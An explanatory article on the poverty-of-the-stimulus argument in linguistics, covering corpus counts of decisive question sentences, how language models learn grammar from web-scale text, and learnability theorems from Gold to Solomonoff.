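# Poverty of the stimulus and whether web-scale text holds enough evidence for human-level language understanding

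## What does it mean to say that text holds enough evidence to learn a language?

The poverty of the stimulus is the claim that a learner's input contains too little evidence to determine the knowledge the learner acquires. The linguist Noam Chomsky named the claim in 1980, and he and many later linguists have used it to argue that part of our knowledge of language is innate. For decades the argument was only about children. Language models, programs that learn to assign probabilities to text, reopened it because they learn a good deal of grammar that nobody programs into them. They also raised the similar question of whether the web, which holds far more text than any child hears, contains enough evidence for a machine to understand language as people do.

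Neither question has an answer until someone says what the evidence has to be enough for, and for which learner.

### The argument

The standard example is the English yes/no question. "The man is happy" goes with "Is the man happy?", and a child who hears many such pairs might conclude that speakers form the question by moving the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "will") to the front. The pairs fit equally well with a rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results only when the subject contains an auxiliary, as in "The man who is tall is happy." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which English speakers reject. Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?" Linguists call the correct rule structure-dependent because a speaker has to treat "the man who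 is tall" as one unit to apply it, whereas the wrong rule requires only word order.

Pearl, in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, reduces the argument to four steps:

1. Children get data from outside, namely the language around them.
2. The data fit more than one hypothesis. Most of the questions a child hears fit both rules above.
3. Children arrive at the correct hypothesis anyway.
4. So they must already have some knowledge or ability that makes the choice for them.

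The evidence that children follow the question rule correctly comes mainly from a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama. Pearl takes it to show that children as young as three know the rule. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that children use the rule consistently from the age of four years and seven months. Pearl also points out that this success cannot by itself show that the input is poor. Children's agreement on a rule is surprising only if the data also allowed a different one.

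People disagree about how much follows from this argument, and much of the dispute over "innateness" is about the gap between a weak conclusion and a strong one. Pearl deliberately draws the weak one, in which "prior" knowledge need not be innate, since a child may have learned it a year earlier from other data. Something must be innate, because kittens hear the same sentences and never learn to talk, but it could be quite general, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Yang and colleagues set out the stronger, traditional conclusion that the learner must have biases specific to language.

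There is also some disagreement about what the argument even is. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, went through the literature and found thirteen different claims in circulation under the one name, among them that children learn fast, that adults make slips of the tongue, and that nobody rewards children for their progress. They kept the version they thought strongest: the sentences that would settle the matter exist, but are so rare that a typical child will not meet enough of them. (Saying that there is no evidence at all invites an objection from the linguist Geoffrey Sampson, who asked how, in that case, the linguist found out what the rule was.) To make the case for any given rule, on their account, a defender has to

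- state what children learn,
- identify the sentences that would teach it,
- argue that nothing else could teach it,
- show that children rarely hear those sentences, and
- show that children learn the rule all the same.

Pullum and Scholz disputed the claim that the decisive sentences are rare, but granted that a child needs them to learn the question rule. Research on language models has since mainly challenged that second premise, because a learner that tracks patterns across a whole body of text might work out the rule from sentences that are not questions.

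### Four kinds of evidence

Whether other sentences can do the work depends on what counts as evidence. Linguists sort it along two lines. Positive evidence indicates that a sentence is possible in the language, and negative evidence that one is impossible. Direct evidence consists of examples of the very rule at issue, while indirect evidence bears on the rule only through some inference. For the question rule, the four combinations look like this:

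| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct positive | Someone asks, "Is the man who is tall happy?" |
| Indirect positive | Someone uses "he" in place of "the man who is tall", a sign that those words form a unit |
| Direct negative | A parent says, "You can't say 'Is the man who tall is happy?'" |
| Indirect negative | A parent repeats the child's faulty question in its correct form, or the faulty form simply never turns up |

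Parents seldom correct grammar outright, and Pearl cites studies in which children ignored the corrections they did get. A parent can also correct a child more subtly by repeating the child's sentence in its correct form, but this helps only if the child notices that the parent meant the new version to replace the original.

Without negative evidence, even the decisive sentence is less decisive than it seems. As Pullum and Scholz note, crediting the linguist Robert Freidin, hearing "Is the man who is tall happy?" shows that speakers may front the main-clause auxiliary, but it leaves open a laxer rule under which they may front any auxiliary. A learner could address this by treating the absence of certain questions as evidence. If the laxer rule were correct, questions like "Is the man who tall is happy?" should occasionally appear, so the longer the learner goes without hearing one, the more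 likely the stricter rule becomes. This inference is available to a learner that reasons about probabilities, but not to one that only checks whether each sentence is allowed.

So whether text holds "enough" evidence depends on the learner as well as the text. Pearl argues that before anyone can say the data fall short, they must specify the correct hypothesis, its rivals, the data available, and what the learner can do with them. A sentence with one clause inside another may be in the input but useless to a two-year-old who cannot yet follow it. Usually the data must also be enough for the child to learn within a limited time. Pearl suspects that the data rarely stay ambiguous forever, and that the real puzzle is how children resolve the ambiguity as quickly as they do. In *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Legate and Yang (2002) centred their reply to Pullum and Scholz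 on this point, arguing that finding some examples of the decisive sentence does not show that there are enough. They compared the rule in question with other rules of grammar, reasoning that if children master one rule as early as another but hear far fewer examples of it, something besides the examples must be helping.

### What a language model learns from, and how to test it

Until recently, nobody could test such claims by training a learner on a body of text and seeing what it learned. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir describe an ideal experiment in which researchers train a powerful learner, with no built-in bias towards the rules of human language, on roughly what a child hears, then inspect what it has learned. Linguists instead had to search transcripts for relevant sentences, which can underestimate the evidence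 by missing indirect examples or overestimate it by counting examples that a real learner might dismiss as noise. Language models can learn from very large amounts of text, but they are imperfect substitutes for the ideal learner because researchers do not know how free of such bias they are and cannot simply inspect their internals to find the grammar they have learned.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole:

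P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model's internal numbers start at arbitrary values. At each position in a large body of text, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that came next and computes its surprisal, −log P, which is near zero for a token the model rated almost certain and grows without limit as the probability falls. The program then adjusts the internal numbers slightly so that the surprisal would have been lower, and repeats this across the whole text. It never labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The model gets almost all positive evidence, although the web also contains grammar guides and linguistics papers that print wrong sentences and label them as wrong, which a toddler never sees.

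This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Chatbot developers then add post-training. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes further training on selected examples, then training with rewards for good answers in fields such as mathematics and coding. Base models give clearer evidence of what a model learns from text, because a chatbot's abilities may come from either stage.

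To test a model's grammar, researchers mostly use minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them grammatical and the other not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. A widely used English test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs in 67 sets. Lan and colleagues give a simple case:

- I know who you talked with yesterday.
- *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday.

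"I know who you talked with yesterday" is grammatical, but "I know who you talked with Mary" is not, because English requires a gap where the person's name would otherwise go. A model that has learned this should assign lower surprisal to "yesterday" than to "Mary" after "I know who you talked with". All seven models tested did, including two trained on less than a year's worth of speech to children.

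Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a word's probability depends on more than grammar. "Splat" is a grammatical but very unlikely way to continue "John would like to eat a freshly made", and the ungrammatical "is" can be quite likely after "The keys to the cabinet". A good pair keeps everything but grammar the same, so that grammar alone should determine which version is more probable. Even then, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, clearly inadequate models have done well on existing sets of pairs. A high score makes it plausible that the text contained the pattern, especially if the pairs are hard.

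### A child's text and the web's

Estimates of how much language a child hears by the age of five vary widely. Yang and colleagues cite three ranges, 15 to 55 million words, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million, and adopt 10 to 50 million as their working range. Lan and colleagues assume about 30,000 words a day, or 11 million a year, and use that rate to convert the training text of language models into years of human exposure. The first five rows of the table below are theirs. The last two apply the same rate to the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for pretraining and to the 33 trillion used to train the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*.

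| Training text | Tokens | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES, transcripts of speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| English Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-J | 402 billion | 36,540 years |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | about 1.4 million years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | about 3 million years |

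These figures are rough. The rate of 11 million words a year is at the high end of the range, and a child who hears only 10 million words in five years would need 57,000 years to hear as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Tokens are also not the same as words, and developers split text into tokens differently. The 12.5 trillion tokens behind *Motif 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers compared, partly because theirs can fit several words into one token. Much of a modern training set is computer code, mathematics and text in many languages, so it does not amount to three million years of English conversation. None of this changes the comparison much, because the gap is far larger than even a tenfold error. On the highest estimate above, 60 million words by the age of five, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text is still roughly 550,000 times what a child hears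 by that age.

The gap matters most for rare patterns. If a construction turned up once in every 100 million words, most children would reach age five without hearing it, but 33 trillion words would contain it about 330,000 times. So a model trained on the web can learn a rule without casting doubt on the claim that a child's input is too poor to teach it. The abundance of examples also makes it striking when a model fails to learn a rule at web scale.

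Lan and colleagues mention that text also leaves out tone of voice, social cues and the surroundings, all of which a child can use. It is not obvious how much their absence hinders a text-only model. Yang and colleagues observe that blind children acquire language without any visual input, so sight is not essential, though these children still have touch, sound and people to talk to.

### The claim about web-scale text

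Rogers (2021) gave a clear early statement of the question about the web in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*. Rogers argued that researchers should choose training text more carefully, partly because linguistic phenomena, as distributed in existing resources, "do not seem to provide the signal" from which the models of the time could learn human-level understanding. Rogers put "understanding" in quotation marks and added that nobody knew the full range of abilities it would require.

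Three kinds of finding supported this claim, some more strongly than others. First, models picked up accidental patterns, such as associating the word "football" with abuse because it often appeared in abusive tweets. Much of that evidence came from small labelled datasets made for particular tasks, so it is weak evidence about the web as a whole. Second, commercial systems made mistakes with basics such as negation. But "not" is one of the most common words in English, so the problem was probably the learner rather than a lack of examples. The third finding, which bears most directly on the claim, concerned rare patterns. A few linguistic phenomena are very common and most are rare, a distribution known as Zipf's law. In an experiment Rogers cites, the language model RoBERTa had learned irregular English verbs before 10 million tokens, yet still struggled with islands after 30 billion. Islands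 are the parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move, as in "*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

Rogers limited the claim to "current" resources and "current" models, and acknowledged that better algorithms might solve the problem without better data. Resources and models have both changed since then. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about a thousand times as much text as the RoBERTa experiment used. The claim is best treated as a 2021 hypothesis that can be tested if "understanding" is first divided into parts that text might supply separately.

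Text holds enough evidence for grammar if a learner can work out from it that "Is the man who is tall happy?" is a possible English sentence and "Is the man who tall is happy?" is not. It holds enough for meaning if the learner can work out that the speaker is asking whether the man is happy and assuming that he is tall. On a stricter view, the learner must also be able to connect "tall" and "happy" with actual height and happiness, a connection philosophers call grounding. Text holds enough evidence for use if the learner can work out why somebody would ask this question, what answer would satisfy them, and when the question is a joke at the man's expense.

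Rogers's best evidence, the trouble with syntactic islands, is about grammar, where native speakers' judgments provide a fairly firm standard to test against. Language use has no comparable standard. Until someone specifies which abilities it should include, researchers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from too little text or a poorly defined target.

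## How often do the decisive sentences occur?

In a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980, Chomsky claimed that a person might go through most of a lifetime without hearing a question like "Is the man who is tall happy?", but he offered no count. When other linguists looked, they found some examples, and the dispute became whether there were enough of them.

### The counts

Pullum and Scholz began with a searchable archive of the *Wall Street Journal*. The fifteenth question in it was "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" A speaker who always fronted the first auxiliary would get this question wrong. They then tried material closer to a child's experience. A script of the television comedy *Mork & Mindy* had two examples, and a recording of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina had three, including "Where's the little blue crib that was in the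 house before?"

From such searches they guessed that at least 1 percent of questions are decisive. They applied this rate to the children who heard the fewest words in a well-known American study, about 10 million by the age of three. If utterances average four words and 30 percent of them are questions, such a child hears 750,000 questions, of which 7,500 would be decisive. If the guess was ten times too high, the child would still hear 750 decisive questions.

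Legate and Yang replied that the recording of Nina was the richest of 56, and counted the examples in all of them. They also counted the examples for a boy called Adam. The table separates yes/no questions from wh-questions, which begin with a word such as "where" or "what".

| Child | Adult sentences | Questions | Decisive yes/no questions | Decisive wh-questions | Share of questions | Share of sentences |
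|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 | 0.068% | 0.030% |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 | 0.045% | 0.020% |

These rates are 15 to 22 times lower than Pullum and Scholz's 1 percent. But by the same calculation, a child who hears 750,000 questions by age three still hears 340 to 510 decisive ones. That is not far below the pessimistic figure of 750, so the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their rhetoric suggests.

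A bigger problem for Pullum and Scholz is that all eighteen examples were wh-questions. Five of them are also doubtful, because a child could take "what" as the subject in a question like "What's that you're drawing?", in which case the verb has not moved past the subject. None of the 66,871 sentences was of the type Chomsky discussed.

The decisive type of sentence seems to be missing from adult conversation too. Sampson (2002), in *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, searched 4.2 million words of British speech from volunteers who taped everything they said and heard for two days. Sampson, who firmly opposes the idea of innate grammar and so had reason to want examples, found none. The recordings did contain 22 clear yes/no questions after an if-clause, such as "If I can eat them all tonight can I have them?" These count against the first-auxiliary rule only if the child applies it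 to the whole string of words. Legate and Yang object that a child who can hear where a new clause begins will start applying the rule there.

Sampson's explanation is that people avoid the form when they speak. They say "Is he happy, the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse?" and keep "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?" for writing, where it is perfectly normal. If so, children may learn it largely from books. That leaves the children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, most of them too young to read, who did produce the bookish form and never the version that fronts the first auxiliary. Sampson suspects that the experimenters had in effect coached them in literary English, but this is a guess, and it does not explain why the children avoided that particular mistake. (Adults do not always avoid it. Sampson once heard a 51-year-old native speaker say "Am what I doing is worthwhile?")

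The newest rates come from PoSH-Bench, a set of training texts and grammar tests that Xiulin Yang (not Charles Yang, Legate's co-author) and colleagues built to study poverty-of-the-stimulus cases. Their 100-million-word corpus mixes speech to children, film subtitles, stories and simple encyclopedia articles. A program flagged 0.22 percent of its sentences as possible direct evidence for the question rule and 0.067 percent for binding, the rule for what a word like "herself" can refer to. A good example for binding is "People like her don't often get themselves murdered", where "themselves" refers to "people" even though "her" is nearer.

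At those rates, the 1.4 million sentences in 10 million words of such text would contain about 3,000 examples for questions and 900 for binding. Both figures are best read as upper limits, because Yang and colleagues deliberately made their filter too broad so that it would remove every decisive sentence, and because more than half the corpus is writing. The broad filter and the written text probably explain why their rate for questions is seven times the rate in Nina's recordings.

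They could identify no direct evidence for a third rule. English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to meet?" to "Who do you wanna meet?", but they cannot shorten "Who do you want to meet the president?" this way. Hearing "want to" in the second question does not help a learner much, because the full form is always allowed. The learner would have to notice that "wanna" never occurs there.

### When is a count high enough?

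Legate and Yang's main comparison was with the rule that an English sentence needs a subject. English-speaking toddlers leave out subjects ("Want cookie") until about their third birthday. On the standard account, they learn the rule from sentences like "There's a man outside", where "there" means nothing and only fills the subject position. Legate and Yang found 140 of these in 11,214 adult sentences, or 1.2 percent. German and Dutch children learn where the verb goes in a main clause at around the same age, again from decisive sentences that make up about 1.2 percent of what they hear. French children learn a similar rule at eighteen months, and the decisive sentences for it make up 7 percent of what they hear.

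So if children learned the question rule from examples by the age of three, they should need about 1.2 percent. Nina's recordings have 0.030 percent, forty times less. (Legate and Yang print 0.068 percent, which is the share of questions; their "40 times" is right for the share of sentences, which is the fair comparison.)

This argument is much stronger than saying that the examples are rare, but it has two weak points. Legate and Yang date the question rule to three years and two months, the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment. Yang and colleagues cite figures from the same experiment in which children under four years and seven months scored only 38 percent correct, and older children 80 percent. If children need another year and a half to learn the rule, the comparison with subjects no longer holds, although the younger children's errors were not the ones a first-auxiliary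 rule predicts.

The other weak point is the assumption that one decisive sentence teaches about as much as another. A question that contradicts the wrong rule may teach more than a single occurrence of "there". Sampson notes that people often start using a new word after hearing it once or a handful of times, and asks why learning a construction should take hundreds of examples. Nobody in this exchange had a theory of learning that would settle the question.

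Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, describe a way to calculate the number. Suppose the learner wants the shortest total description of its grammar plus everything it has heard. Adding a restriction to the grammar costs some bits. Once it is there, the learner no longer has to spend bits on a possibility that never arises, so each relevant sentence gets a little cheaper to describe. The restriction is worth learning when the savings have covered the cost, which gives a number of occurrences needed, and then

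years to learn = occurrences needed ÷ occurrences per year.

Hsu and colleagues took the yearly rates of occurrence for 17 constructions from a 385-million-word corpus of American English. By their estimate, some could be learned within a few years, while others would take longer than a human lifetime. They advise against taking these times literally. The times roughly halve if the learner's starting grammar has 200 symbols rather than 100,000, but the ranking of the constructions stays the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the times.

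Getz (2019), in *Acquiring wanna*, reports estimates from earlier work by Hsu and Chater that, by this method, the rule for "wanna" would take between 320 and 38,442 years to learn. Getz also cites a search of 700,000 adult utterances to children, in which contexts that forbid "wanna" came up only 12 times, and in three of those the adult said it anyway. The rule looks like an ideal case for innate knowledge, and textbooks have used it as one, citing an experiment in which children broke it only 8 percent of the time.

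But when Getz repeated the experiment with more careful prompts, children between three and seven used the forbidden "wanna" 47 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for adults. Many of the prompts in the earlier experiment had stopped after "wants", which may have led children to pause between "want" and "to". So the evidence for the rule is extremely rare, and children go years without knowing it. This contradicts the claim that they know the rule from the start, but doesn't explain how adults come to know it.

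### The arithmetic of rare events

Zipf's law says that a word's frequency multiplied by its frequency rank is roughly constant. In *Who's afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, Charles Yang illustrates this with a collection of text in which "the" occurs almost 70,000 times and "of", the next most common word, just over 36,000. If the law held exactly, the thousandth most common word would occur about 70 times and the ten-thousandth about 7. Constructions follow a similar pattern, with many rare ones, and a larger collection of text includes more of them.

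If a pattern occurs in a fraction *f* of sentences, a learner who reads *N* sentences should expect to see *Nf* examples. Each sentence has a 1 − *f* chance of not being an example, so the chance of seeing none is (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is very nearly e^(−*Nf*) when *f* is small.

Take 5 million sentences for a child, which is within the usual estimates, and 500 billion for the web, or about 10 trillion words at 20 words a sentence:

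| Rate of the pattern | Expected in 5 million sentences | Chance of none | Expected in 500 billion sentences | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5 | 0.7% | 500,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | 95% | 5,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000005 | over 99.99% | 0.5 | 61% |

The rates in the table are illustrative. Counts of real constructions this rare in web pretraining text are hard to find, so nobody can say with much confidence how many of the patterns linguists care about fall in each row.

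The formula also shows what a search that finds nothing can rule out. If the expected number of examples is above 3, the chance of finding none is below 5 percent. Nina's and Adam's recordings therefore rule out, with reasonable confidence, a rate for the decisive yes/no question above 3 in 66,871 sentences. At that rate, a child could still hear more than a hundred examples in the 2.5 million utterances they might hear by age three. Sampson's 4.2 million words set a tighter limit. If children hear the question no more often than those British adults did, a child who hears 10 million words should expect to hear it at most about seven times.

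Combinations of patterns can easily be as rare as one sentence in a trillion. If two patterns each occur independently in one sentence in a million, they occur together in one sentence in a trillion. The expected number of examples on the web is then only 0.5.

That matters only if the learner has to see the combination. The linguist John Kimball argued in 1973 that sequences like "may have been raining" are too rare for children to learn from. Pullum and Scholz point out that a child who knows what kind of verb follows each of "may", "have" and "be" can put the sequence together without having heard it. (Kimball was also wrong about the rarity. Sampson found 61 such sequences in the British recordings, a rate at which even a child who hears little speech would hear about one a week.) Missing combinations are a problem only where two patterns interact in a way that can't be learned from each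 one separately.

The figure of half an example also depends on the patterns being independent, which is sometimes a fair approximation. Sampson multiplied the separate rates of six features of English verbs, such as negation and the passive, and the products predicted fairly well how often the features combined. But two patterns typical of contracts will occur together far more often than the product of their rates predicts, and a pattern from contracts will hardly ever occur with one from teenage conversation.

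The product can be far off, as it is for the question rule. In a sample of 80,500 words from the British recordings, Sampson counted 44 statements in which a subject containing a clause came before the verb. At that rate, 4.2 million words would contain about 2,300. If there had been even one matching yes/no question for every hundred such statements, the search should have found about 23. It found none, as one would expect if speakers avoid the combination.

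Examples are also spread unevenly through a child's life. Four of Nina's fourteen examples came from one session, mostly because the adults were looking for dolls. When examples cluster like this, more children will hear none than e^(−*Nf*) predicts, and others will hear many. On the web, thousands of examples may come from copies of a few pages.

### Where the text comes from

A larger corpus can contain less of what a learner needs. Pullum and Scholz cite a count in which one type of shortened relative clause, as in "the book written by her uncle", occurs 31 times in 10,000 words of journalism and once in 10,000 words of conversation. Other patterns are more common in speech. In more than 222,000 uses of "n't" in mixed texts, they found only two followed by "not", as in "We can't not go", and both were in quotations from speech. A linguist who searched only print would think this pattern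 almost impossible to learn from examples.

"Wanna" is the clearest case. Yang and colleagues found it in 0.011 percent of the sentences in a 100-million-word Wikipedia corpus, or fewer than 500 sentences. They trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia and on their child-oriented text, and tested both on pairs like "When do you wanna laugh?" and "*Who do you wanna laugh?" With 100 million words of the child-oriented text, the models chose correctly 92 percent of the time. With the same amount of Wikipedia they scored 66 percent, which is not reliably better than guessing because the three training runs differed so much. With 10 million words of Wikipedia they scored 26 percent, well below chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that these models were relying on which question words tend to go with which verbs.

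The effect seems real for Wikipedia, where the amount of text was the same, but it is less clear that it carries over to the web. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written web text, scored only 44 percent on the same pairs, which Yang and colleagues also attribute to a lack of "wanna" in the training text. But Noh and Song (2026), in *Do BabyLMs Wanna Learn Wanna Contraction?*, built another test from recordings of speech to children, and GPT-2's score on it was close to perfect. So its low score on the first test may have more to do with how Yang and colleagues built their pairs than with its training text.

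### Learning from the frequent part

Charles Yang thinks the search for rare sentences is misguided. In the blog post *Big Data Considered Harmful* (2016), Yang argues that any regularity children learn from what they hear must be visible in common words, and that the long tail is mostly noise that children are better off ignoring.

The argument rests on a proposed law of learning. As Yang states it in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, a learner extends a rule to all *N* items it could apply to only if no more than *N* ÷ ln *N* of them fail to support it. An item counts against the rule if the learner has never heard it follow the rule.

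Children learning English learn that any ordinary singular noun can follow either "a" or "the". Adam's mother used 914 nouns with at least one of these words, but only 30 percent of them with both. That leaves about 640 nouns that fail to support the rule, well over the limit of 134 for a set of 914. A child who took all 914 into account would never learn the rule. Among her 50 most frequent nouns, however, 43 appeared with both words, and the other 7 are within the limit of 12.

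Yang makes the same case for words like "asleep", which cannot come before a noun (nobody says "the asleep child"). English has at least 41 of them, but only 12 occur in 6 million words of speech to children. Eight of the 12 appear in a context that shows they behave like phrases such as "in bed". The other 4 count as exceptions, which is just within the limit for 12 words. If children knew all 41 words but had this evidence for only 8, the 33 exceptions would be far over the limit. On this account, children can learn the rule because they have not heard most of the words.

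This explains how a child could get a general rule from little text. It works best for rules about classes of words, where a child can generalize from the common members to the rest. The question rule is different, because the words in "Is the man who is tall happy?" are all common and only the arrangement is rare. Yang and Legate argue that children do not learn this rule from examples at all.

If Yang is right about children, the web's extra text is mostly material that human learners do without, though a language model can still use it. The web probably has thousands of examples of "ablaze", so a model doesn't need to infer how the word behaves from a dozen more common ones. But this only works for single words and fairly fixed patterns. *The sparseness of linguistic data*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log from when the web held about a trillion words, describes searching for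 the first three words of a routine email from an accountant and getting no results. Most grammatical sequences of words have never occurred anywhere, and a model that handles them must have learned something more general than a list of what people have written.

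## What can be proved about learning a grammar from sentences alone?

Many grammars fit the sentences a learner has met, and the learner has to settle on one that goes beyond them. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied when a learner can find the right one from positive evidence alone. Some of their theorems make this look impossible and others make it look easy. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about who chooses the sentences and what counts as success.

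### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and learning as a guessing game. An opponent picks a language from a class the learner knows in advance, then presents its sentences one at a time. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but each must appear eventually. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language from the class. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on. There is no deadline, and the learner need not know when it has succeeded. A class is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every language in it, whatever order the opponent chooses.

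Take a class of languages with only one letter:

L₁ = {a}, L₂ = {a, aa}, L₃ = {a, aa, aaa}, and so on, plus L∞ = {a, aa, aaa, …}

Each Lₙ allows up to *n* a's, and L∞ allows any number. A cautious learner always guesses the smallest language that contains every sentence it has seen. It eventually gets every Lₙ right, but if the language is L∞, it keeps raising its guess forever. A bolder learner might switch to L∞ after a thousand sentences. If the opponent picks L₂ and presents only "a" and "aa", this learner will wrongly settle on L∞.

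No cleverer strategy works. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a proof for any chain of this kind, in which the opponent proceeds as follows:

1. Present "a" over and over until the learner names L₁.
2. Add "aa", and keep presenting both strings until the learner names L₂.
3. Carry on in the same way, adding the next longer string each time the learner names the current language.

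If the learner never names the current Lₙ at some stage, the opponent keeps presenting sentences of Lₙ forever, and the learner fails on that language. If the learner gets through every stage, all the strings of a's have appeared, so the language is L∞, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often. Every learner therefore fails on some language in the class, however much memory or computing power it has. The regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, contain the same chain, as do richer families that linguists have used to model grammar.

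Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as evidence that children need innate knowledge of language, but Johnson shows that both supporters and critics often misread it. The theorem is about classes of languages, and doesn't show that any individual language is too complex to learn, as some thought. A learner that always guesses English will always be right about English, and the languages in the example are very simple. Others replied that a learner could treat a sentence's absence as evidence that it is ungrammatical, but this doesn't help in Gold's setting, because the opponent can withhold a grammatical sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner.

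Johnson objects that Gold's criterion for success has little to do with how children succeed. It is too hard in one way, because the learner has to cope with every possible stream of sentences, including a thousand repetitions of "a", while a child only has to cope with ordinary talk. It is too easy in another way, because it sets no deadline. Children do have one, and Johnson cites an estimate of about 4.3 million sentences. With a fixed deadline, no learner can be guaranteed to tell even two languages apart if they share enough sentences, because every sentence it receives in time might belong to both. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's, which proves that no calculator can produce every truth of arithmetic but has never caused problems for people using calculators.

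### Which classes can a learner identify?

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are identifiable. Every language L in the class needs a finite set of its own sentences, now usually called a tell-tale, that rules out all the smaller alternatives. More exactly, there must be a finite set T inside L such that no language L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

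Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can guess L without the risk that the truth is some smaller language inside L. (If the learner is a computer program, some procedure must also be able to list the tell-tales.)

In Gold's example, the longest string in Lₙ is a tell-tale by itself, because every language in the class that contains it also contains the rest of Lₙ. L∞ has no tell-tale. If the longest string in a finite set of its sentences has *m* a's, then Lₘ contains the whole set but is smaller than L∞. The class becomes identifiable if we remove L∞. It also becomes identifiable if we keep L∞ but include no finite language beyond L₅₀, because then only L∞ contains a string of 51 a's.

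Every finite class passes Angluin's test, so Gold's theorem doesn't prevent a child from learning a language by choosing among finitely many grammars, as in Chomsky's later proposal that languages differ only in the settings of a fixed set of parameters. But Angluin also found an infinite class that passes and has no particular connection to human language. Its members are patterns such as "x and x", where x stands for any nonempty string. A learner in Gold's setting needs some restriction on its hypotheses, though not necessarily one about grammar.

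### When the sentences come from a random source

People who talk to children do not withhold sentences to mislead them. In a 1969 thesis, James Horning assumed instead that sentences come at random from a grammar with a probability attached to each rule. Horning's learner weighs a grammar's simplicity against the probability it gives to the sentences seen so far. For a large class of these grammars, Horning proved that the learner's chance of choosing the wrong grammar approaches zero as the sample grows.

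When sentences are drawn at random, the absence of longer strings is evidence for the smaller language. Suppose all sentences within each language are equally likely. Any string of up to ten a's then has a probability of 1/10 under L₁₀ but only 1/20 under L₂₀. If twenty sentences in a row have ten a's or fewer, that sample is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable under L₁₀ as under L₂₀. Psychologists call this the size principle. Pearl describes it as a modern answer to the "Subset Problem", in which every example of a narrow rule also fits a broader one.

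The same reasoning can measure the evidence from never seeing questions like "Is the man who tall is happy?" If a laxer grammar that allows such questions would produce one in a fraction *f* of sentences, then *N* sentences without any favour the stricter grammar by about e^(*Nf*) to 1. With 5 million sentences and a rate of one in a million, that is 148 to 1. At one in 100 million, it is only 1.05 to 1, which is almost no evidence, but 500 billion sentences of web text would settle the question even at that rate. The learner may also start with a preference for the laxer grammar. If the stricter one takes ten more bits to write down, a learner that halves its confidence for each extra bit begins at 1,024 to 1 against it. The odds become even once the learner has seen enough sentences that the laxer grammar would be expected to produce about seven such questions, and none has appeared.

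Sampson's British recordings had no examples of the correct question either, so a learner that treated every missing form as ungrammatical would rule out both the correct and the incorrect question. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to estimate how often people would use a form if it were grammatical.

Sampling sentences at random makes more classes identifiable only if the sentences' probabilities are limited in some way. Angluin showed in 1988 that if the sentences can have any probabilities, no more classes are identifiable from random samples than when Gold's opponent chooses the sentences.

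Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, require only that a computer program could generate the text if it had coin flips for everything unpredictable. They write the text as a string of 0s and 1s. Let μ be the probabilities that the source gives to possible texts, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies them. Their ideal learner considers every possible program at once. It gives a program of length *l* a weight of 2^(−*l*), so that short programs count most, and predicts each symbol from the weighted mixture. If *s*ⱼ is the expected squared difference between the learner's probability and the true one at the *j*th symbol, then

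s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

The sum on the left runs over an endless text but stays below a fixed number, so the expected error has to shrink towards zero. Ray Solomonoff (1978) proved this theorem. The main idea is that the mixture includes the source's own program, with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so the learner gives any text at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. Its total surprisal, the quantity that training reduces in a language model, is therefore at most K(μ) bits higher than that of someone who knew the source. Each prediction error adds to this excess on average, so the total expected error is limited too.

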